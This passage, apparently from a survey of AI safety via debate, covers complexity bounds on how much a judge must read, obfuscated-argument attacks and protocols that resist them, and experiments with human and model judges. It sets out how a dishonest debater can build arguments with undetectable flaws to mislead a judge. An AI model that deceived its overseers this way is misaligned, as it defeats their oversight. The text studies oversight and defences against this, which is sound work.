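
Long messages reduce the number of exchanges, but in the parity debate the judge had to read them. With two messages, the judge has to check a list of a million bits. Alice can spare the judge this work by also writing the running parity next to each bit, which shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

Suppose the bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and Alice falsely claims that the number of 1s is odd. The true running parities are 0, 1, 0, 0. She has to end with 1, so she might write 0, 1, 1, 1. Bob points to the third entry. The judge reads Alice's second entry, the third bit and her third entry, which are all 1. The third entry should be 0, because adding a 1 to an odd count makes it even, so Bob wins. With a million bits, the judge needs 20 bits to read Bob's pointer and three more to check the step.

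Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination, and use it to prove their bound on the number of bits a judge has to read. It works for any circuit whose gates have two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. He can also point to the last gate if its output contradicts Alice's answer. The judge reads the pointer, the output of that gate and its two inputs, which total log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates. For about a million gates, this gives the 23 bits mentioned earlier.

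A debate that follows a path through the circuit can require the judge to read far more than cross-examination does. Suppose Alice claims that the circuit outputs 1. At each OR gate, she points to one of the gate's inputs that she says is 1, and at each AND gate, Bob points to one that he says is 0. The path ends at an input bit, which the judge looks up. This reverses the construction that turned debates into circuits. The judge reads every choice and the input bit, so the number of bits read is the depth of the circuit plus one. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, that is 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination. The path consists of up to 1,000 short messages, while cross-examination uses one message of a million bits, followed by a pointer.

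Irving and colleagues describe a human version of cross-examination. A critic claims that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The defender replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and the argument continues until only one small inference is left. If the inference is valid, the critic loses and can't move on to another lemma, because the critic named this one as the first mistake. People might be able to check such an inference without knowing what its terms mean, but Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, since a step may look logical but contain a hidden flaw.

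They also consider a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. In theory, debates can still reach PSPACE with this judge, just as a novice can check a game of Go one move at a time. But they think people restricted this way may be weaker judges or make more mistakes.

### Every PSPACE debate with a few bits of reading

Cross-examination can also reduce how much the judge reads in debates that already have polynomially many messages. Normally, the judge would run its algorithm on the whole transcript after such a debate. With cross-examination, Alice instead writes out every step of that computation as a circuit, and Bob points to an error. If the circuit has 10¹² gates, the judge only has to read about 43 bits, whatever the length of the transcript.

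This is one half of a theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which states that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the algorithm receives advice, a string of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the question. The advice is needed because their definition allows a different judge for each size and doesn't require a single algorithm that can produce them all.

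For the other half, suppose the judge reads at most a·log n bits. What it reads next can depend on what it has read so far, but there are only about nᵃ places where it could look. The debaters can leave out exchanges that the judge could never look at. Whenever the honest debater's strategy depends on an omitted reply, that debater can imagine any reply and continue as if the opponent had given it. The shortened debate has polynomial length, and a table of polynomial size, supplied as advice, specifies where the judge looks and how it rules. An algorithm with polynomial memory can then work out who wins, using the search described earlier.

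Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for inputs of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a question that depends on every input bit, and their upper bound does depend on the problem, because it grows with the size of the judge's circuit. For a circuit with n³ gates, or 10¹⁸ for an input of this size, the bound is about 63 bits, which is still very little.

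A judge that tosses coins can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input and the judge may err at most a third of the time, it still has to read at least log n − 3 bits, which is about 17 for a million-bit input.

It is also hard to prove that any particular problem needs much more than the minimum. If some problem in NP required log n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates, by the cross-examination bound. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for a specific problem of this kind is about 5n, so proving that the judge needs even six bits more than the minimum would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

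All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the PSPACE debate, the debaters must play optimally in a game with exponentially many positions. In cross-examination, Alice writes out the entire computation, and Bob must find an error that may affect one gate in 10¹². The theorem accounts only for what the judge reads, not for the debaters' work.

Both debaters also have to know the judge's circuit. If the judge is a person or a large language model, the debaters may not have a description of it that lets them write out its reasoning gate by gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such opaque judges as an open problem, along with the question of how many bits a judge needs when the answer depends on human values.

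## What each extra level costs debaters with limited computing time

The 2018 table of classes assumes that Bob always finds the flaw in a false argument. Real AI systems have limited computing time, and Alice can exploit this by building an argument whose flaw neither she nor Bob can find. Bob may then lose even if he knows that her conclusion is wrong.

### One false sub-claim among 10,000

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 100 ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob picks a range, and she divides it into 100 smaller ranges in the same way.

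Alice could split any of the 100 ranges, so her argument has 10,000 sub-claims at the second level, and exactly one is false. Bob has run the test too, so he knows that a false one exists, but he would have to learn something about the secret factor to find it. If he guesses at both levels, he reaches the false sub-claim in one debate out of 10,000. Even then the judge couldn't check it, because the range is still enormous. Narrowing the range to a single number would take about 154 levels.

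Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument. They use a similar example with two ranges, though they doubt it would fool a judge. Bob could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors, so Alice's failure to find a factor proves little. Barnes and Christiano worry more about arguments that look just like honest ones, and they give a general recipe for making such arguments.

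Suppose F is false and Alice wants to defend it. She picks a statement P that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and claims "P" and "if P then F". One of these must be false, but nobody knows which. She then splits each of them in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, Q and R:

| Sub-claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If Q then P | P is false and Q is true |
| If "if Q then P", then P | P is false and Q is false |
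| If R then "if P then F" | P is true and R is true |
| If "if R then (if P then F)", then "if P then F" | P is true and R is false |

Exactly one of the four sub-claims is false. If P, Q and R are independent, each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Twenty levels would produce about a million sub-claims, only one of them false.

The judge can't distrust every long argument in which each step matters, because many honest arguments are like that too. A dishonest Bob can claim that an honest argument must contain a flaw he can't locate, and an honest Bob says the same about an obfuscated argument. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two apart, because almost every step of the obfuscated argument is correct, as is every step of the honest one. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in debates between people about physics problems, and as far as they could tell, they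 could construct an obfuscated argument for every problem they were studying.

They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, where the judge uses coin tosses to check a single message from Alice. The debaters can guarantee that an argument is sound only if they have time to write it out and check it, so the huge arguments that put debate in PSPACE are no longer safe.

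### Doubly-efficient debate

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscation by limiting debates to arguments that the honest side can check in full. Their method, doubly-efficient debate, requires the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge must work much faster than the honest debater and may ask for only a few human judgements.

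The halving debate already meets these requirements if the computation is short enough. Suppose it has a million steps. Alice runs it once and keeps a record. Bob reruns the disputed stretch before each choice, so he always knows which half is wrong. Since the stretch halves each time, he computes at most about two million steps in total. After 20 halvings, or 40 messages, the judge checks one step, which takes at most one human judgement. Cross-examination needs only two messages to do the same.

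Both methods assume that people always give the same answer to the same question. For judgements that vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a third protocol, which goes through the computation step by step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. She and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the bit. Neither of them can bias the result alone.
3. If Bob thinks her probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge collects human answers about that step.

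One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of human judgements this protocol needs depends on how sensitive the result is to people's answers, not on the length of the computation. If shifting the probabilities of those answers by one percentage point can shift the result's probability by up to K points, the number of judgements is proportional to K². Even for K = 1, the formula gives about 20 million judgements for one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer judgements. The protocol guarantees that the honest side wins a single debate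 with a probability of at least 60%, so the judge would have to repeat the debate to be confident in the result.

These protocols cover problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve by consulting people at every step. They also cover problems in NP or MA relative to human judgement, where Alice supplies a solution and an argument for it that people could check given enough time. These classes are near the bottom of the hierarchy, so the 40 messages in the halving debate reduce the judge's work but don't take the debate to level 40.

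Alice also has to produce an argument in which a person could check every step, and this may be far longer than her own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a model that has learned shortcuts during training. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. Alice could instead write down her own 1,000 steps, let Bob pick one, and explain only that one, for a total of 2,000. But Bob then has to know which of the 1,000 steps is wrong without seeing the explanations, so obfuscation becomes possible again.

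The same post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she relies on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains a factor, which he knows and she probably doesn't. This works only if Bob can make up problems with known answers that Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, producing even one solved example is too hard.

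### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a sub-claim to continue with and says whether his probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off his probability was, and she gains only if she gets the direction right.

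If Alice claims that none of 100 ranges contains a factor, Bob can say that each claim is 99% likely to be true. Neither of them knows where the factor is, so Alice will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw equally well at the next level, his error will be about a hundredth of a percentage point. Bob can therefore keep her reward small without knowing where the flaw is.

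However, a dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. If Alice's conclusion requires all 100 sub-claims to be true, he can give each a 99% probability of being true while maintaining that it is certain one of them is false. Each of his estimates is then only one percentage point too low, even though he rejects the true conclusion with certainty.

To rule this out, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing each correct answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all 100 sub-claims has ρ = 100. If the conclusion depends on a majority and two-thirds of the sub-claims are true, ρ is only 4. An honest Alice who can't find a stable argument may lose, so the protocol can reject true claims, but it doesn't need stability to protect the judge from false ones.

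The proof allows Bob an amount of computation that includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob needs a strategy adapted to the particular Alice he faces. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem, which used a faulty definition of stability in an earlier preprint.

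### Object to the argument or pick a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. In one example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The debaters and the judge agree on the rule for combining the sub-claims (here, a majority vote), a limit on how sensitive an argument may be, and the number of levels, d.

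1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If these answers don't imply her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the answers. If it exceeds the limit, he objects and wins.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation.
4. Alice defends her answer to that sub-claim by splitting it in turn, and the process repeats.
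5. After d levels, a person checks the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer was right and loses if it was wrong.

To calculate the sensitivity, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. If changing the answers to some group of sub-claims would overturn the conclusion, the weights in that group must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition for every such group. Li and colleagues show that it equals the stability parameter ρ.

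Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her. At least 17 of these answers must be wrong for her to lose the majority, so Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. If she claims only 50, a single error would overturn her conclusion. Each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50.

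For this calculation, Bob only needs to know how the answers combine, so he doesn't have to read any of the papers. But in the original PSPACE debate, he had to find the false sub-claim himself.

### Why the chance of catching a lie shrinks with depth

Suppose Alice's claim is false and her argument passes the sensitivity test, with a limit of 4. Correcting all her wrong answers would overturn the conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all her answers add up to at most 4. Bob picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight, so he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/4.

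If he does, Alice has to defend another false claim at the next level, where the same argument applies. The chance that Bob picks a wrong answer at every level, so that the person at the end sees a false one, is therefore at least

1/4 × 1/4 × … × 1/4 = 4^(−d).

With five levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. Running it 1,024 times raises the chance to at least 63%, and about 4,700 runs raise it to 99%. Searching the full tree of sub-claims, which has 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion, would take millions of times longer. Repeating the debate doesn't hurt an honest Alice, who wins every run if she can answer all the sub-claims and her argument stays within the limit.

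The number of runs depends heavily on the sensitivity. The table assumes five levels, with 99 sub-claims per split and the same kind of split at every level.

| Rule and Alice's answers | Errors needed to overturn the conclusion | Sensitivity | Order of runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all 99 true | 50 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Majority, 66 true | 17 | 3.88 | 880 |
| Majority, 60 true | 11 | 5.45 | 4,800 |
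| Majority, 50 true | 1 | 50 | 310 million |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | 9.5 billion |

When every sub-claim must be true, random sampling is no faster than checking every leaf, even if each split only divides the argument in half. If both halves of a million-step argument must be right at every split, the sensitivity is 2 and the argument has 20 levels, so Bob needs about 2²⁰ runs, or about one for each step.

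The protocol deals with Alice's argument about RSA-2048. Splitting the possible factors into 100 ranges gives a sensitivity of 100, so Bob objects immediately. But he can also object to an honest mathematical proof, which is highly sensitive because one wrong step can invalidate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters might prove mathematical sub-claims in a form that a computer can check, and use debate for sub-claims that rest on less exact evidence.

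The newer protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

### A limit on every protocol that treats judgement as a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no method of checking such an argument can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and see the answers. Their bound counts every judgement that the judge asks for or Bob looks up. If every split has a sensitivity of at least 4, checking a five-level argument with 90% reliability takes at least 820 of these judgements.

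Because the argument is sensitive, for any method that uses m judgements there is a group of leaves that would overturn the conclusion if all their answers changed, but the method has at most an m/1,024 chance of checking at least one of them. If it checks none of them, it gets the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

The proof assumes that no two leaves ask the same question, since otherwise one judgement could settle many of them. It also applies to a particular argument, so Alice may face a lower bound if she finds a less sensitive one. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with the bound because, although its judge needs only one human judgement, its debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion leaves.

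Human judgements might have some structure that a protocol could exploit. Chen and colleagues show that if a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle's answers, a single prover can convince the judge with one oracle query, provided that a cheating prover is limited to polynomial time. They suggest this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. But the result applies most directly to databases, which can be converted into this form, and nobody has shown that a low-degree polynomial can describe human judgement.

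Chen and colleagues also have a result that works with a black box. If changing at most a fraction ε of the human answers never changes a computation's result, a single prover can convince the judge with about 1/ε judgements, which is on the order of 1,000 for ε = 0.1%. The judge doesn't need Bob because a false result requires many wrong answers, which random checks are likely to find.

### The same ten messages in two models

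In the protocol of Li and colleagues, each level takes two messages, one in which Alice splits a claim and one in which Bob objects or picks a sub-claim, so five levels take ten messages. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, ten alternating messages would reach level ten of the polynomial hierarchy, and one debate would be enough to catch a lie because Bob would always pick a false sub-claim. If Bob has to pick at random, he catches a lie in only about one in 1,024 ten-message debates in the worst case, and each further level divides that chance by four.

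The number of runs remains manageable if the depth grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. With a sensitivity of 4, a question of size 1,000 might then need ten levels and about a million runs. But debates reach PSPACE because their depth can grow as fast as the question's size, or faster. With 1,000 levels and the same sensitivity, Bob would need about 10⁶⁰² runs. All-powerful debaters can use the extra depth to settle harder questions without these repeated runs.

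## Experiments with formats of fixed length, 2018 to 2026

Researchers have tested debates far shorter than the ones that reach PSPACE. Most formats have two to six messages, and none has a message limit that grows with the size of the question.

Each format still matches a string of quantifiers. In these experiments one debater defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so in this section ∃ stands for a choice by the honest debater and ∀ for a choice by the opponent. When both write at the same time, the honest debater has to choose without seeing the opponent's message, so each simultaneous exchange adds ∃∀ to the string, whichever side is honest. The strings describe what perfect players could achieve, and only the oldest experiment had players who were close to perfect.

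### Debates about pixels

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters see the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, sees only the pixels they show it. One debater names the right digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total. They can't lie about a pixel, and they may only show pixels that contain ink. The judge then picks whichever of the two digits better fits the revealed pixels.

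Irving and colleagues trained the judge on random pixels before the debates and then left it unchanged. Both debaters used a search algorithm that could consult the judge freely and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. Because the judge was an algorithm and the debaters searched so thoroughly, the formula applies almost literally. In the four-pixel game, its quantifiers are ∀∃∀∃∀ if the honest debater shows the first pixel. If the liar shows it, they are ∀∃∀∃, because the liar's choices of digit and first pixel merge into one message.

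The honest side won 85.2% of games with four pixels and 88.9% with six. Without debate, the judge identified the right digit from random pixels 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. Comparing these figures overstates the benefit of debate because the judge's task was also easier in the debate, where it chose between two digits instead of ten.

A variant in the same paper gives a fairer comparison. The liar doesn't commit to a digit and wins if the judge picks any wrong one, so the judge again chooses among all ten digits.

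| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar uncommitted | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar did not have to commit to an answer, debate added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. The rest of the gain came from requiring the liar to commit, which also cut the judge's options from ten to two.

The step from four pixels to six doesn't isolate the effect of length either. The two extra messages add two pixels of evidence, and Irving and colleagues trained a separate judge for each number of pixels. These changes alone raised the judge's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points when the pixels were chosen at random, without a debate. A cleaner test would use the same judge and six pixels throughout, and compare six messages of one pixel each with two messages of three pixels each.

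The experiment contains one clean comparison of quantifier patterns. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when moving first (∃∀∃∀) and 68.4% when moving second (∀∃∀∃). The judge, the number of pixels and the number of messages were the same, so having the last message raised the honest debater's win rate by 17 percentage points, compared with 14 points in the games with six pixels.

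Some of the remaining errors had to do with the rule that debaters could show only inked pixels. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. An honest debater could have proved that a digit wasn't an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rule didn't allow it.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, with one pixel per debater. They found lying extremely difficult, but they played informally and left a proper study to others.

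### Reading questions with the story in view

In 2022, two studies from New York University tested human judges on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three short quotations. The two arguments were independent, so this was one simultaneous exchange, ∃∀.

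The judges were 194 crowd workers. They could see the whole story but had only 90 seconds per question, which was too little time to read it all. Depending on the question, they saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had passed both of the researchers' tests for tempting wrong answers. Accuracy on these was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

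Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because they contained no rebuttals of each other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a second turn. Ten professional writers wrote the counter-arguments, one for each existing argument. This gives two simultaneous exchanges, ∃∀∃∀.

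Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, gave one verdict after the arguments and another after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each verdict, could again see the story, and could abstain. In a control condition, they saw only quotations.

When the payments strongly rewarded judges for abstaining if unsure, the share of correct verdicts rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the counter-arguments. The control, which had no arguments, showed a similar rise, from 63.3% to 66.7%. When judges did not abstain, they were right about 82% of the time at first and 83% afterwards in both conditions. With weaker rewards for abstaining, the share of correct verdicts fell from 72.8% to 72.2% with arguments and stayed at 74.8% without them. None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

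### Longer debates with the story hidden

A year later, researchers at the same university got a positive result after changing several parts of the design at once. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) again used QuALITY, but hid the story from the judge completely. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of the university's debate team. Each message could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations so that debaters could not pass off invented ones as real.

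The debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously. The judge then commented, one debater wrote, and the other replied, and this cycle repeated until the judge stopped the debate. A three-round debate had the pattern ∃∀∃∀∃∀ if the honest debater spoke first after the openings, and ∃∀∃∀∃ if the opponent did, because the opponent's opening and next message merge into a single ∀.

The scoring rule for judges discouraged long debates. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who started at 50% could gain at most one point, so continuing more than 20 times could never improve their score. The debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

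Judges were right in 84% of the debates between humans and 74% of the consultancies with a human expert, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the difference was not significant. The GPT-4 debates were longer, averaging 3.8 rounds, but 35% of the material they quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for the human debaters. Repeated material does little to help the judge, so the number of rounds overstates the effective length of the GPT-4 debates.

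Michael and colleagues think some debates ended too early. In 25% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the judge stopped after one round, and in another 8% the judge stopped right after changing sides, so nobody could answer the new reasoning. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates, so these two groups together contain about eight debates. If one more round had corrected all of them, accuracy would have risen by about five percentage points.

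Even that overstates the support for the idea, because the researchers looked for causes only in the debates that went wrong. A judge who stops after one round may usually be right. Comparing the short debates with the long ones would not help either, since judges presumably continued when they found a question hard. A more common problem, in 46% of the wrong verdicts, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story.

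### Model debaters and one round against several

In 2024, experiments with language models as debaters fixed the number of rounds in advance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues), each debate had three simultaneous rounds, for a total of six statements of at most 150 words each, in the pattern ∃∀∃∀∃∀. The debaters argued over questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judge could not see the story, but the debaters' quotations from it were verified. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters, and a second model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each statement.

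Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. In a variant where human judges could comment or ask questions after each round, their accuracy was the same.

Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill while keeping the number of rounds at three. When two copies of the same model debated, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants led to more wrong verdicts.

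*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that Khan and colleagues found three-round debates no more accurate than one-round debates. It also reports a similar finding by Kenton and colleagues (2024), who tested debate on a wider range of tasks and found its clearest benefits in reading comprehension.

Arnesen and colleagues also compared debates of different lengths, training a separate model for each length. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates with two simultaneous turns (∃∀∃∀) before a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge that had no access to the story. Across 433 questions, this training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. They then trained another model for debates with a single turn (∃∀), and the judge did equally well. The second turn gave the debaters a chance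 to reply and the judge more text to read, but neither seems to have helped.

Their baselines separate the effect of replies from the effect of text more directly. In "double consultancy", two consultants argue for opposite answers and write two speeches each without seeing the other's, and the judge reads all four together. Since a consultant learns nothing between speeches, the two speeches amount to one message. The format is therefore a single simultaneous exchange with as many speeches as a two-turn debate. The judge was right 77% of the time after debate, 75% after double consultancy, and 68% after seeing one consultant at a time. So most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy came from reading both sides rather than from replies.

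The match isn't perfect, because the consultants had trained to persuade a judge on their own rather than to beat an opponent. They also repeated themselves, and by the end of training 98% of the quotations in their second speech came from the first.

Replies may still matter on hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues called a question hard if an early version of their debater picked the wrong side when it could choose. Debate beat double consultancy by only 0.3 points on easy questions (82.5% against 82.2%), but by 3.7 points on hard ones (65.7% against 62.0%). They don't report a significance test for this gap, so it is weak evidence at best.

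### Human and model judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments use judges who already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to assess claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and model judges on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three simultaneous rounds, with at most 100 words per statement, so the pattern was again ∃∀∃∀∃∀. The debaters' advantage over the judges was greater knowledge of the subject, rather than access to a hidden story.

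Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading one debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while the accuracy of those who talked to a consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several human judges' answers by weighted voting produced the largest gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Model judges were much more accurate before the debate but improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

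The human result needs some caution because judges in the debate condition started with accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers had recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. If the debates had only left judges guessing at random, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points, more than half of the observed gain.

Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carries over to related questions that the judges hadn't seen debated. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with p = 1.0, the data give no statistical support for the claim. All their debates had three rounds, so the study can't show whether one round would have been enough.

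The following table gathers the formats. Where it gives two patterns, they depend on which debater moves first.

| Experiment | What the judge saw | Messages | Pattern | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, four pixels | The pixels and two named digits | The liar's digit, then 4 pixels in turn | ∀∃∀∃∀ or ∀∃∀∃ | 85.2% |
| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | The pixels and two named digits | The liar's digit, then 6 pixels in turn | ∀∃∀∃∀∃∀ or ∀∃∀∃∀∃ | 88.9% |
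| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story for 90 seconds, quotations, arguments | 2, simultaneous | ∃∀ | 71.7% on half the questions; 73.3% without arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story for up to 5 minutes per verdict, quotations, arguments | 4, in two simultaneous pairs | ∃∀∃∀ | 72.2%; 74.8% without arguments (weak reward for abstaining) |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations and arguments | 2 simultaneous, then in turn; 2.7 rounds on average | For three rounds, ∃∀∃∀∃∀ or ∃∀∃∀∃ | 84%; consultancy 74% |
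| Khan and colleagues | Quotations and arguments | 6, in three simultaneous pairs | ∃∀∃∀∃∀ | People 88%, models 76%; consultancy 78% and 54% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Quotations and arguments | 4, in two simultaneous pairs | ∃∀∃∀ | 77%; about the same with one pair |
| Carro and colleagues, single human judges | Arguments | 6, in three simultaneous pairs | ∃∀∃∀∃∀ | 57.6%; 41.3% before the debate |

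Counting the symbols gives the level only when the debaters take turns, so three simultaneous pairs don't count as level six.

### Why the early studies found no benefit

Something other than the shortness of the debates probably explains the null results from single exchanges in 2022. The two-turn study added a second exchange to existing arguments and also got a null result, though this doesn't rule out that a third or fourth would have worked. In later comparisons of one round with several, a single exchange did about as well as two or three once the story was hidden.

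Time pressure probably doesn't explain why reading arguments failed to help judges. In a pilot for the one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and judges who read arguments did about equally well with all three. In the second study, judges had five minutes per verdict and still didn't benefit.

Weak debaters are harder to rule out. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments from the two-turn study, and the average ratings were above 7 out of 10. They judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the other side. The writers were at least doing what a debate requires, although the researchers were rating their own study.

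The visible story is therefore the best remaining explanation. Judges who could search the story were already right about two-thirds of the time with no help. In Khan and colleagues' study, unaided human judges were right 60% of the time and unaided model judges 48%, so debate had more room to improve their accuracy. Similarly, Carro and colleagues summarise Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results as showing that when debaters had no hidden information, judges weren't consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered directly. But those comparisons also involve different tasks, and none of these studies showed the story to some judges and hid it from others while keeping the debates the same.

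The choice of baseline also matters. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone, which is a demanding test. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where the judge sees only the evidence that one side chose to quote. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges saw no evidence. Part of the later success may therefore come from the quotations, which had also helped in 2022.

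Arnesen and colleagues suggest that extra rounds didn't help because either their debaters didn't refute each other properly or the judge didn't use the refutations. Their design can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require varying the strength of the judge and the debaters separately, as some of the 2026 experiments on critiques and rebuttals begin to do.

The questions may also be unsuitable for testing debate length. If one quotation from the story answers the question, the honest debater can give it in the opening statement, and nothing the opponent writes should change the verdict. Michael and colleagues tried to avoid such questions by keeping only those that needed more than one or two sentences of context, but an opening statement has room for several short quotations. A second exchange can help only if the first leaves the judge with a misleading claim that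 the judge can't recognize as misleading but the other debater can expose. None of these studies selected its questions for that.

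## Experiments that add a critique and then a rebuttal

Three research projects in 2026 tested debate on tasks where a critique can easily be wrong, such as competition mathematics and programming. Alice writes her own solution rather than defending an assigned answer, and the judge, who can see the whole problem, decides whether her solution is correct. The projects compare showing the judge the solution alone (A), the solution with Bob's critique (AB), and the solution with the critique and at least one further reply. In two of the projects, the only further reply is a rebuttal from Alice (ABA).

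They don't cover the methods, also called "debate", in which several models discuss a question and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats these methods as a separate line of work. They are a different game because no judge chooses between two sides.

### Training a model to solve mathematics problems

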